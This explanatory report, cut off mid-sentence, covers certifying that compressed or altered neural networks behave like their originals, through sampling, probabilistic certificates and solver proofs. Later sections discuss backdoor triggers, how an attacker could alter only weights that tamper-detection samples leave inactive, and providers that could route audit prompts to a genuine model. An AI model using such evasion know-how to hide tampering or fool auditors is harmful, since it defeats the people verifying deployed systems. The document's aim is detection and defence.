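# Certifying that a compressed or altered neural network still behaves like the original

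## How compression changes a network, and what "the same behaviour" can mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Compressing a trained network produces one that is smaller or needs less computation, so it can run on a phone, in an aircraft computer or on a chip inside a particle detector. Compression also changes the function, so the network that engineers tested is not the one that runs. Equivalence verification is the study of how to establish, ideally by mathematical proof, how much the behaviour of two such networks can differ. In this report, the reference network is the original, and the altered network is the one meant for deployment, whether it was produced by compression, retraining or tampering.

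### Layers, scores and confidence

Most methods in the field handle feed-forward ReLU networks. Numbers go in at one end, pass through a fixed sequence of layers and come out at the other. Each layer takes the list of numbers x from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases) and applies ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", which replaces every negative number with zero:

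next x = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(t) = max(0, t)

Each entry in the resulting list is the output of one neuron. ReLU makes the network's function piecewise linear, with many flat pieces joined at creases, and this shape makes exact reasoning about such networks possible. Without ReLU, the whole stack would collapse into a single matrix multiplication.

A classifier usually leaves ReLU off the last layer and produces one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Designers add the softmax function to turn the scores into something like probabilities. Softmax gives class k the confidence e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j), where z_k is the score of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become confidences of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it doesn't change the answer, but the confidences show how far the top class leads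 the others.

### Why engineers shrink networks

Aircraft collision avoidance is the field's standard example. ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, began as a table. For each combination of distance, angles, speeds and a few other quantities, it holds a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) starts from a copy of the table that had already been shrunk by a factor of 180. That copy still took over 2 GB, while the limit for legacy avionics was under 120 MB. A neural network trained to reproduce the scores needed only 2.4 MB, and in simulated encounters it performed better than the table on most safety and operational measures.

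The operational system nevertheless relies on certified tables, as Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*. The networks became a benchmark instead. Researchers have spent years verifying, pruning and re-verifying a public family of 45 of them. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, with 13,305 weights and biases in total. At 32 bits each, these take up about 53 KB, which is tiny by modern AI standards.

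CERN compresses networks more to save time and chip area than to save storage. Protons collide in the Large Hadron Collider 40 million times a second and produce hundreds of terabytes of data per second, far more than anyone can record. A hardware filter, the Level-1 trigger, therefore has a few microseconds to decide which collisions to keep, and whatever it discards is lost. One useful clue is the type of particle that started a jet, a narrow spray of particles from the collision. The networks that classify jets run on FPGAs, chips with configurable circuitry, and in the fastest designs every multiplication in the network takes up its own area of the chip.

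*PQuantML* (Niemi, Petrovych and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much compression can save there. Its jet classifier takes 16 measurements, has hidden layers of 64, 32 and 32 neurons, and picks one of five classes. An unpruned 8-bit version reached 76.9% accuracy and used 60,089 of the chip's small logic blocks. A pruned version, with the number format tuned for each weight, reached 76.3% and used 3,895. Most engineers would probably accept a loss of 0.6 points of accuracy for a fifteenfold reduction in logic blocks, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the smaller circuit makes the same decisions as the larger one.

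### Quantisation, pruning and distillation

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to a grid. If the grid has spacing s, called the scale, a weight w is stored as the integer q = round(w/s), which the network converts back to s·q when it runs. The restored value is within s/2 of w unless w lies beyond the end of the grid, in which case q is set to the integer at that end and the error can be much larger.

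The 4-bit format in *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) keeps only an integer code from −7 to 7 for each weight and one scale for each row. A row with scale 0.0635 and codes 4, −1, 0, −4 and 2 stands for the weights 0.254, −0.0635, 0, −0.254 and 0.127. *Algebraic Integer Quantization for Machine Learning Applications* (2026) describes a simple way to choose the scale, which is to match the largest absolute value in a block of weights to the end of the integer range. One unusually large weight then widens the gaps between the values available to every other weight in the block.

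A million weights take 4 MB of storage at 32 bits each. At 8 bits each, they take 1 MB, plus a little for the scales.

Many quantised networks also round the intermediate values that pass between layers. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) describes how the hardware adds up the products of integers, rounds the sum to the grid and clips it to the permitted range. Each layer therefore introduces new error, whose size depends on the input. In the paper's toy example, the same weighted sum comes to 2.57799… in exact arithmetic, 2.5780 in floating point and 2.57 in fixed point. The same weights can therefore define slightly different functions, depending on the arithmetic used.

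Engineers can quantise a finished network, which takes few resources, or train with the rounding already in place so that the weights adapt to it. Niemi and colleagues warn that quantising a finished network to fewer than 8 bits can substantially reduce its accuracy.

Pruning removes weights, or whole neurons, that look unimportant. Deleting individual weights (usually the smallest) leaves a matrix with many zeros, which saves little computation on hardware that multiplies by the zeros anyway. Deleting whole neurons makes the matrices smaller but may remove useful weights along with the useless ones. Either way, engineers usually train the network more afterwards, which changes the remaining weights too.

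Pruning has an erratic effect on accuracy. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) pruned and retrained small jet classifiers. A network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons started with 74.96% accuracy. With a fifth of its neurons removed, it scored 74.97% after one retraining pass through the data. With half removed, it scored 55.59% after a tenth of a pass and 73.87% after a full one. A deeper network, with four layers of 20 neurons, fell from 74.64% to about 34% when 30% of its neurons were removed, and a full pass of retraining did not restore its accuracy.

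In distillation, engineers train a new, smaller network (the student) to imitate the outputs of the old one (the teacher). The ACAS Xu networks were made in much the same way, with a table as the teacher. The student's weights bear no relation to the teacher's, and the two networks may have different numbers of layers. Some of the most efficient verification methods match the two networks layer by layer, so they generally can't be used after distillation. Quantisation preserves the correspondence between layers, and after pruning a verifier can restore it by putting zeros where the missing neurons were, as *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) does.

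These categories overlap. A quantiser that sets its own bit widths can set some to zero, which prunes the values concerned. *SCRAMJet* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a jet classifier built as a transformer, a more elaborate architecture than the ReLU networks above. To save chip area, the training procedure reduced some of the network's internal channels to zero bits. Those channels still carried signal during training, but the deployed version dropped them. The same saved network scored 72.35% with the channels and 65.2% without them, and the training curve showed no sign of the loss. Setting a minimum bit width fixed the problem.

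### From accuracy to equivalence

Accuracy on a test set is the usual evidence that compression did no harm, but two networks with the same accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. For example, if each is right on 75% of inputs and they never err on the same one, they disagree on half of the inputs.

An average also doesn't show where the disagreements fall. Boniol and colleagues took five of the 45 public ACAS Xu networks and compared their advisories with the original tables, state by state. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it was a turn. The "clear of conflict" states take up a large part of the table, so an overall percentage would mostly reflect the easy cases. The five networks are a small, arbitrarily chosen sample, but the gap is wide in all of them.

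A stricter notion of sameness has to cover every input in some region. The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden neuron and one output:

reference network: y = 1.96 · ReLU(1.04x)

altered network: y′ = 2.0 · ReLU(1.0x)

Rounding both weights in the first to one decimal place gives the second. This is quantisation with scale 0.1 and codes 20 and 10.

| Input x | Reference y | Altered y′ | Difference |
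|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0192 | 1.0 | 0.0192 |
| 1 | 2.0384 | 2.0 | 0.0384 |
| 2 | 4.0768 | 4.0 | 0.0768 |

For positive x, the gap is 0.0384x. Rounding only the inner weight, from 1.04 to 1.0, would open a gap of 0.0784x. Rounding the outer weight up then closes 0.04x of it. Errors in different layers can partly cancel, so adding up the rounding errors weight by weight would overstate the gap.

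The strictest standard is exact equality, which requires identical outputs for every input. This pair meets it only where x is zero or negative. Rounding weights almost always breaks exact equality for some input, but other kinds of conversion can preserve it. Boniol and colleagues re-encoded the ACAS Xu tables as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no tests. Each diagram took 1.8 to 2.8 MB, against 944 MB for a table, and returned the same advisory as the table for every state in it, though the diagrams don't keep the scores. After fixing the vanishing channels, Sharma and colleagues compared their finished circuit with the trained model on 1,310,720 outputs and found no mismatch.

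Their case also shows why the choice of reference matters. Had they kept the faulty version, a circuit could have matched the deployment-mode model bit for bit and still scored seven points below the level expected from the training curve. The damage occurred in the switch from training mode to deployment mode, so a comparison that uses the deployment-mode model as its reference cannot detect it.

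### ε-equivalence

For quantised and pruned networks the natural relaxation is to allow a small difference. Two networks f and f′ are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs X if

‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ < ε for every x in X.

The bars stand for a measure of the size of a list of numbers. The most convenient choice is the largest difference in any single output, though Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, also consider the sum of the differences and the Euclidean length. Instead of checking a chosen ε, one can compute the largest difference anywhere in X, as Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) do in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, and any ε above that number then satisfies the condition.

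The example pair is ε-equivalent for ε = 0.04 when x lies between −1 and 1, because the gap never exceeds 0.0384 there. If the interval extends to 2, the claim is false, because the gap at x = 2 is 0.0768. An input like this, on which the two networks violate the property, is called a counterexample. A claim of ε-equivalence must therefore specify both ε and X.

The certified region is the set of inputs for which a guarantee has been established. It is often a box. For their jet classifiers, Teuber and colleagues let every measurement vary independently by between 0.1 and 3 standard deviations. For networks that read handwritten digits, they used much smaller regions, such as all the images that differ from a given one by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. A certificate for a hundred such regions applies only to inputs close to one of those hundred images.

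### Top-1 equivalence and the 2ε rule

Often only the decision matters, not the scores. Two classifiers are Top-1 equivalent on X if they choose the same class for every input in X.

Even with a small ε, ε-equivalence does not guarantee that two networks choose the same class. Say the reference network gives two classes the scores 2.00 and 1.95, and the altered network gives them 1.92 and 2.03. Each score has moved by 0.08, so the networks satisfy ε-equivalence for ε = 0.1 on this input, yet the altered network chooses the second class instead of the first. The reference network's confidence in its choice was only about 51%, so a small change in the scores was enough to reverse it.

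Something similar happened with ACAS Xu, where Julian and colleagues observed that the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores. When they trained a network to minimise the average squared error in the scores, it gave the same turning advisory as the table only 72% to 74% of the time. They then changed the training objective to penalise scoring the best advisory too low or the others too high, since these errors can change the ranking. Agreement on turns rose to between 90% and 94%.

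What rescues the inference from scores to decisions is a sufficient lead. Suppose every score changes by less than ε, and suppose that on some input the reference network's winning class k leads every other class j by at least 2ε. In the worst case the winner loses almost ε and the rival gains almost ε, so

f′_k − f′_j > (f_k − ε) − (f_j + ε) = (f_k − f_j) − 2ε ≥ 0.

Class k still wins. In the example above, the lead was 0.05 and the rule required 0.2, so the rule gave no guarantee. No smaller threshold works in general, because when the lead is even slightly below 2ε, some permitted changes reverse the order.

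The implication also fails in the other direction. Adding 5 to every score of a classifier leaves its decisions unchanged, but ε-equivalence then fails for every ε up to 5. In some of their digit-reading benchmarks, Teuber and colleagues found different results for the two properties on the same pair of networks and input region. Which property to prove depends on how the network's outputs are used. ACAS Xu combines the scores for several intruding aircraft before it picks an advisory, so the scores themselves matter.

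The 2ε rule cannot prove Top-1 equivalence across a connected region in which the reference network's top class changes. The network's scores vary continuously with its input, so somewhere between two inputs with different top classes, the top two scores are tied and the lead is zero. No positive ε satisfies the rule there. Top-1 equivalence across the whole region would require the altered network to switch classes at exactly the same places, which is very unlikely after pruning or rounding. Teuber and colleagues therefore consider Top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space. They propose δ-Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same class only where the reference network's confidence is at least δ.

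### What counts as having established it

An equivalence certificate is a verified statement that an altered network and its reference network satisfy a chosen equivalence property on a certified region. The certificate only compares the two networks, so if the reference gives wrong outputs in that region, a certificate of exact equivalence guarantees that the altered network gives the same wrong outputs.

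The method behind a certificate is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound. Teuber and colleagues prove that their tool, VeryDiff, is sound, but they don't guarantee that it is complete. If it runs out of time, the networks may or may not be equivalent. A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because anyone can check it by running both networks on that input.

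Li and colleagues argue that requiring a compressed network to stay close to the original on every input is too strict for practical use, because a network that deviates on 0.5% of inputs fails just as one that deviates on 10% does. They would instead certify that the difference stays within ε on at least a stated proportion of the input region, measured by volume. An engineer choosing between those two networks does need the percentages, but volume is a poor measure of importance. In ACAS Xu, most of the volume represents situations with no other aircraft nearby, so a compressed controller could meet a demanding percentage while going wrong mainly in the close encounters it is meant to handle.

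Rare misbehaviour is also a concern when someone has deliberately chosen the inputs that trigger it. An adversary may tamper with the reference network before compression, interfere with the compression, or edit the altered network afterwards. The planted behaviour can be confined to such a small part of the input space that random sampling is unlikely to find it.

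## The case for comparing the two networks on samples

The simplest way to compare two networks is to run both on the same inputs and count how often their outputs differ. The tester only needs to send inputs and read outputs, without seeing the weights or understanding how the networks work internally. Size and architecture hardly matter, so the method works on a distilled student that shares no layers with its teacher, and on a language model behind a company's web interface. It also tests the program that will actually run, including its rounding and bugs. If the inputs come from real use, the result measures how often users will encounter a difference.

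The comparison doesn't require labelled data either. An engineer can run a month of unlabelled recordings through both networks and look only at the recordings on which the networks disagree.

### Equal accuracy and changed answers

The result of a comparison on samples depends heavily on what testers count. Suppose that after compression a share *a* of the answers change from right to wrong, and a share *b* from wrong to right. Accuracy changes by *b* − *a*, so the two shifts can cancel, whereas the flip rate is their sum, *a* + *b*. If 7% of answers change from right to wrong and 6.5% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by half a percentage point even though 13.5% of the outcomes change. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) uses this definition of the flip rate to compare quantised image-and-text models with their originals, question by question.

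The first large-scale evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks from scratch at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning. They also tested several kinds of quantisation. Their main test was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Besides measuring accuracy, they counted the classes whose accuracy shifted significantly relative to the overall figure, and the test images, out of 50,000, on which the compressed networks' most common answer differed from that of the uncompressed networks.

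| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a new usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The smaller counts may not reflect real effects of compression. A test of 1,000 classes at the 5% significance level flags about 50 by chance, so 58 or 68 affected classes are little evidence of an effect. Converting a network to 16-bit floating point barely alters it, so the 2,019 changed images in that row probably reflect differences between batches of trainings. The counts for heavy pruning are far above both of these levels. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the usual answer changed on a tenth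 of the images.

The affected images were mostly hard ones. An uncompressed network classified 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. When 85 people labelled a sample, they judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others.

Hooker and colleagues compared populations of networks, whereas *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed language models with the models they came from. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by choosing one token after another. The models had 6 to 70 billion weights, so the largest was over five million times the size of an ACAS Xu network. Across six quantisation schemes and seven tests, accuracy stayed within about 2 percentage points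 of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Only one scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate values, produced a negligible number of flips. The flip counts leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise them by 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tests.

Dutta and colleagues use the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's top two options, to explain why so many wrong answers become right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-weight model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Small errors reverse narrow leads more easily, which is also why the 2ε rule requires a sufficient lead. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that scores 60% on a four-option test would lose 3.0 points from changed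 right answers. Its wrong answers would also change on 5.3% of the questions, and at least a third of those should become right. If exactly a third did, accuracy would fall by about 1.2 points, with a flip rate near 5%.

Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, has the same weakness, because it averages over tokens and a better prediction of one can offset a worse prediction of another. Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting either the flip rate or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each token, the divergence is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over the vocabulary, where P and Q are the probabilities from the reference and the altered model. On MMLU, the divergence ranked compressed models in almost the same order as the flip rate did. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) objects that the divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common in models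 quantised to very few bits. If Q is almost zero where P is not, one token can dominate the average.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) evaluates five models of 3 to 14 billion weights on four reasoning tests. Quantisation lowered accuracy by at most 3.1 points, and the confidence intervals overlapped throughout, so a standard evaluation would have passed all five. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) examines individual responses where the overall bias score did not change significantly. On two of the test sets, 13% to 14% of responses had flipped, and on a third, 21% had. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes measuring the overlap between the questions the original model answers correctly and those the quantised model answers correctly, and applies this measure to models stored in 8 bits down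 to 2.

Testers also have to sample the right kind of task. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a 4-bit version of the small language model Qwen3-1.7B lost 2.6 points on one multiple-choice test and gained almost 3 on another, but its output became incoherent when it had to write freely. A multiple-choice score depends on comparing a few given options, whereas in free writing each odd token becomes part of the input for the next.

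### How many samples it takes

Suppose the networks disagree on a share p of the inputs that occur in use. One random input misses the disagreement with probability 1 − p, and N independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. For 95% detection, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

N ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

| Share of inputs with disagreement | Chance that 10,000 samples show none | Samples for 95% detection |
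|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 3 million |

The formula also gives an upper bound on p for a given number of samples. If 10,000 independent samples show no disagreement, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights or the dimension of the input, so sampling scales well. Whether three million samples are a lot depends on the application. A network that ran once per collision at the Large Hadron Collider would process that many in under a tenth of a second. If p were one in a million, it would also disagree with its reference 40 times a second. For a medical scanner, three million independent scans may be more than anyone has.

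The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. Ten thousand consecutive video frames contain much less information than ten thousand separate scenes. A test set from last year provides little evidence about a type of input that first appeared this year.

### Certificates for a share of the inputs

A probabilistic certificate turns this reasoning into a formal guarantee. The most developed example concerns compilers, which translate a trained network into fast code for a particular chip. Compilers merge and reorder operations, and adding floating-point numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly, so the compiled network sometimes outputs a different class from the original. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the compiled network as a black box and bounds how often this happens.

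Let p be the probability that the two networks choose different classes on an input drawn from a distribution D. The user sets a tolerance θ, a margin η and an error budget δ. ProCerDCL returns one of three verdicts: YES, meaning p ≤ θ; NO, meaning p > θ + η; or NONE, meaning there is insufficient evidence. The probability of a YES is at most δ when p > θ, and the probability of a NO is at most δ when p ≤ θ + η. This guarantee holds if the sampled inputs are drawn independently from D and each network always gives the same answer to the same input.

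The algorithm draws an input, runs both networks and records whether they disagree. From k disagreements in n draws it computes a confidence interval for p. It stops with YES once the whole interval lies at or below θ, and with NO once the whole interval lies above θ + η. Repeated checks give chance more opportunities to mislead, so the tool either divides δ among the planned checks or uses a kind of interval that remains valid however often one looks. If neither condition is met, it gives up after about

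N = [(√(3θ) + √(2(θ + η))) / η]² · ln(1/δ)

draws. With θ and δ at 1% and η at 0.5%, N is 22,105.

In the main experiments, D is the uniform distribution over all points within some Euclidean distance of one test image. These points form a high-dimensional ball, and almost all of its volume lies near its surface, so a typical draw is the original image plus random noise of nearly constant strength. The developers covered 24 image-classification tasks, with networks of 60,000 to 80 million weights, and two widely used compilers. On 21 of the tasks, they checked 20 images per compiler with a tolerance of 0.1%. Of the 840 verdicts, 817 were YES, 19 were NONE and 4 were NO. The median number of draws per verdict was 13,312.

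For a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the tool certified 48 of 50 balls at a tolerance of 0.1% but only one at 0.01%, with an average of two million draws per image. When the radius was halved, it certified all 50 at 0.01% with about 130,000 draws each. With an error budget of 1% for each verdict, about eight of 840 verdicts could be wrong. The tool did better than this in a trial with known disagreement rates, giving no false YES in 5,000 runs where the rate was above θ + η.

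PROVERO, an older method, needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as ProCerDCL when searching for the largest ball in which a single network's answer stays the same. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it must return yes or no even when p lies between θ and θ + η.

The developers also planted faults. When they distorted one layer of the ResNet-18 by 20% before compiling it, only one of 1,000 ordinary test predictions changed. In samples drawn around the test images, the rate at which only the compiled network left the original class rose from 0.025% to 0.21%, and ProCerDCL returned NO for 16 of 30 images. Part of ProCerDCL's advantage over ordinary testing is the number of samples, since a thousand draws at a rate of 0.21% would show only about two disagreements.

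ProCerDCL's results were more mixed on a real compiler bug. The bug changed 1,942 of 10,000 ordinary predictions, so testing would have exposed it. ProCerDCL returned NO for 21 of 30 images, but YES for three because the bug didn't affect their neighbourhoods.

SimCert, the tool with which Li and colleagues certify a stated share γ of an input region, draws no samples. The region is a box around an input x₀ in which each varying input can move by up to r. With the inputs uniformly distributed and independent, γ is also a lower bound on the probability that the two outputs differ by at most ε. To establish this, SimCert works through both networks layer by layer and finds two linear functions of the input, one always below the difference f − f′ and one always above it. It computes the mean and variance of each, and applies Bernstein's inequality to limit how often either can stray beyond ±ε.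 For a quantity Z with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean, the inequality is

P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

An earlier method, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the range of the quantity but not its variance. Compression errors tend to vary little, so Bernstein's inequality usually gives a better bound. That bound can still be very loose, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. One input x is uniform between −1 and 1, the lower function is 0.09x − 0.45, the upper is 0.03x + 0.40, and ε is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement within ε on 13.9% of inputs, and Bernstein's on 23.6%. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one drops below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9, so a direct calculation from the same two functions guarantees 77.8%.

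The tests covered the 45 ACAS Xu networks, digit classifiers with three or four layers of 1,024 neurons, and a pruned image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons. On the three-layer digit classifier, with 15 pixels free to vary and γ at 99.99%, SimCert certified an average r of 0.032, compared with 0.021 for PROVEN.

For the image classifier, Li and colleagues also ran NeuroDiff, a sound tool that bounds the largest possible difference. With 5% pruning and 30 pixels free to vary, NeuroDiff guaranteed agreement within ε for every input up to r = 0.310. SimCert reached 0.372 by allowing exceptions in 0.01% of the box. Across four levels of pruning, SimCert's r was 9% to 20% larger, a modest gain for giving up the guarantee on every input. The gain looks much larger when measured by volume, because lengthening each of a box's 30 sides by 20% makes its volume over 200 times larger.

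ProCerDCL's certificate can be wrong if its random sample is unrepresentative, though the user controls the probability of this. The method needs only the networks' outputs and has handled networks with tens of millions of weights. SimCert's bound doesn't depend on which samples are drawn, but it requires all the weights of both networks and so far works only for plain feed-forward designs.

### Tests built to reveal tampering

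A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a network, and it usually appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a face recogniser might work normally until someone puts on a certain pair of glasses. The owner doesn't know the trigger, but planting a backdoor usually changes many weights, and those changes may also affect the network's behaviour on other inputs.

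He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, designed inputs that expose such side effects. They start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels in small steps to increase

S = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²,

the squared size of the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights W. A large S means that even a slight change to the weights will move the outputs. The adjustments stay small, so that whoever runs the network can't easily tell a test from normal traffic. The owner stores the correct outputs for a handful of these "sensitive samples", sends the samples to the deployed network and looks for any difference.

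One sample isn't always enough to detect a change. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero for an input, the weights that lead out of it have no effect on the result, so that input won't reveal a change to them. For this reason, He and colleagues choose a set of samples that together activate as many neurons as possible.

The test needed fewer than ten sensitive samples, even when the network returned only its top class. On a face recogniser with a planted backdoor, one sample detected the change 94.1% of the time and three detected it every time. On an image classifier whose precision had been reduced from 32 to 8 bits, the detection rate rose from 50% with one sample to 99.1% with five. Ordinary images did much worse. On a tampered traffic-sign reader, two ordinary images detected the change only 10.6% of the time, compared with 100% for two sensitive samples.

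*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) looks for inputs, called markers, close to a decision boundary, where a small shift changes the class. One of its methods pushes a test image just far enough to make the network misclassify it. Another perturbs all the weights at random and keeps the images whose class changes. A third uses random black-and-white pixels, on the theory that training only loosely fixes boundaries far from real data. If each marker changes class with probability p after tampering, at least one of s independent markers will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^s. This is the earlier sampling formula with a larger p. For 99% detection, the owner needs seven markers if p is one half and about 460 if p is 1%.

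In tests on handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary images changed class after quantisation, light pruning, retraining or watermarking, while up to 79% of the best markers did so after pruning. With a planted backdoor, about 5% of ordinary images and 46% of the random-pixel inputs changed class. At the lightest pruning settings, the weights had changed, but either no change showed up on the markers or accuracy on the 10,000 test images was exactly the same as before.

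Both methods test something narrower than whether a compressed network is safe to deploy. He and colleagues acknowledge that their samples cannot distinguish a malicious change from a benign update. A network that its owner has quantised on purpose will correctly fail the test. These fingerprints are therefore most useful after compression, to check that the deployed network is the compressed one the engineers approved. They also depend on the attacker being careless about side effects. In one of VerIDeep's examples, ten samples together activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. An attacker who changed only the weights leading out of the other 800 would not change any of the ten outputs.

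### Checking which language model a company serves

Customers who use a language model through a company's interface (an API) face a similar problem. The company may say that it runs a public model at full precision but run a quantised copy to save money. Most language models choose their tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same model can give different text, and a single mismatch does not prove that the company is running a different model.

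In *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), the tester collects one sample of answers from the API and another from a trusted copy of the model, using the same prompts, and counts the positions where the tokens match in each pair of answers. If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples should match as often as answers within one sample. To see how large a gap can arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the gap each time.

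The test detected quantised or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had released, some by more than a different language model would have. Such a discrepancy may be due to a misconfiguration rather than a cheaper model.

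A dishonest provider might recognise the test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, therefore use ordinary prompts and request only one answer to each from the API. They generate many answers to each prompt with the trusted copy, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), and score every answer by how high its tokens rank among the copy's own predictions. If the models are the same, the API answer's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's scores. Its positions over many prompts should then be spread evenly, which a standard statistical test can check.

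Providers can also divert only part of their traffic to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed as ln(1/δ)/(εq), where δ is the accepted chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of traffic diverted and q is the chance of detecting the substitution from one diverted answer. This is the same sampling calculation with p = εq. For a small Qwen model served at 4 bits instead of 16, q was 0.42 on a prompt that allowed widely varying answers, so 72 queries would suffice if the provider diverted 10% of the traffic. On a prompt that allowed little variation, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate.

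The newest test, *API-TAIL* (2026), detects most substitutes at that 10% level with 400 requests. In 12 of 16 settings, its detection probability was at least 96%. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which the test detected at most 7% of the time on long answers from the developer's own platform.

### When an adversary chooses the input

All these guarantees concern inputs drawn from some distribution, but an adversary who has planted a backdoor can choose inputs without regard to it. Suppose the backdoor acts only when an 8 × 8 patch in one corner of the image shows a particular black-and-white pattern. A random black-and-white image contains that pattern with probability 2^−64, or about 5 × 10^−20. To find it with 95% probability, a tester would need about 5.5 × 10^19 samples, which would take about 1,750 years at a billion per second. Recordings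 from normal use may never contain the pattern, in which case p is zero under the test distribution and no number of samples will reveal the backdoor. The adversary can still present the pattern whenever it is useful once the network is in service.

If ProCerDCL certifies that the networks disagree on at most 0.1% of a region, the certificate remains true even if the trigger lies in that 0.1%. Something similar happened in ProCerDCL's own robustness experiments, which tested whether the compiled network keeps the class of the original image. The certified balls were often several times larger than the distance at which a directed attack had already changed the class. The attack follows the network's gradients to the one bad direction, in which random noise almost never points.

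Testers can run such directed searches too, and a counterexample found that way is as valid as any other. If the search finds nothing, the tester knows only that this search failed. The (1 − p)^N formula doesn't apply, because the inputs weren't random draws. Ruling out a trigger in a region requires an argument that covers every input in it.

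## The case for proof: putting both networks into one solver query

Nobody can test every input, even for a small network. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, but trying 100 values of each in every combination would take 10 billion runs and still leave gaps between the tested points. A 784-pixel image has about 10^236 possible versions even if every pixel is either black or white. A proof can cover a whole region of inputs at once.

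This matters most where a single bad output could cause an accident. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, consider formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems. Collins Aerospace, which supplied some of the competition's networks, needs approval from aviation authorities for products of this kind. It regards checks on the trained network as a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions, which a low failure rate on samples can't establish.

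Equivalence proofs can also save work. If engineers have spent years testing the reference network, a proof that the altered network's outputs stay within a small ε of the reference network's lets them reuse much of that evidence. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) also suggests that when a large network takes too much computation to verify repeatedly, engineers could prove it equivalent to a small one and carry out the remaining proofs on the small one.

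### Turning the claim into a search

A claim about every input in a region is false exactly when the region contains a counterexample. A verifier can therefore describe a counterexample as a list of constraints and pass them to a solver. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it has found an input on which the networks disagree. If it proves that no such values exist, the claim is true.

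For the small example pair from earlier, with x between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.04, the constraints are:

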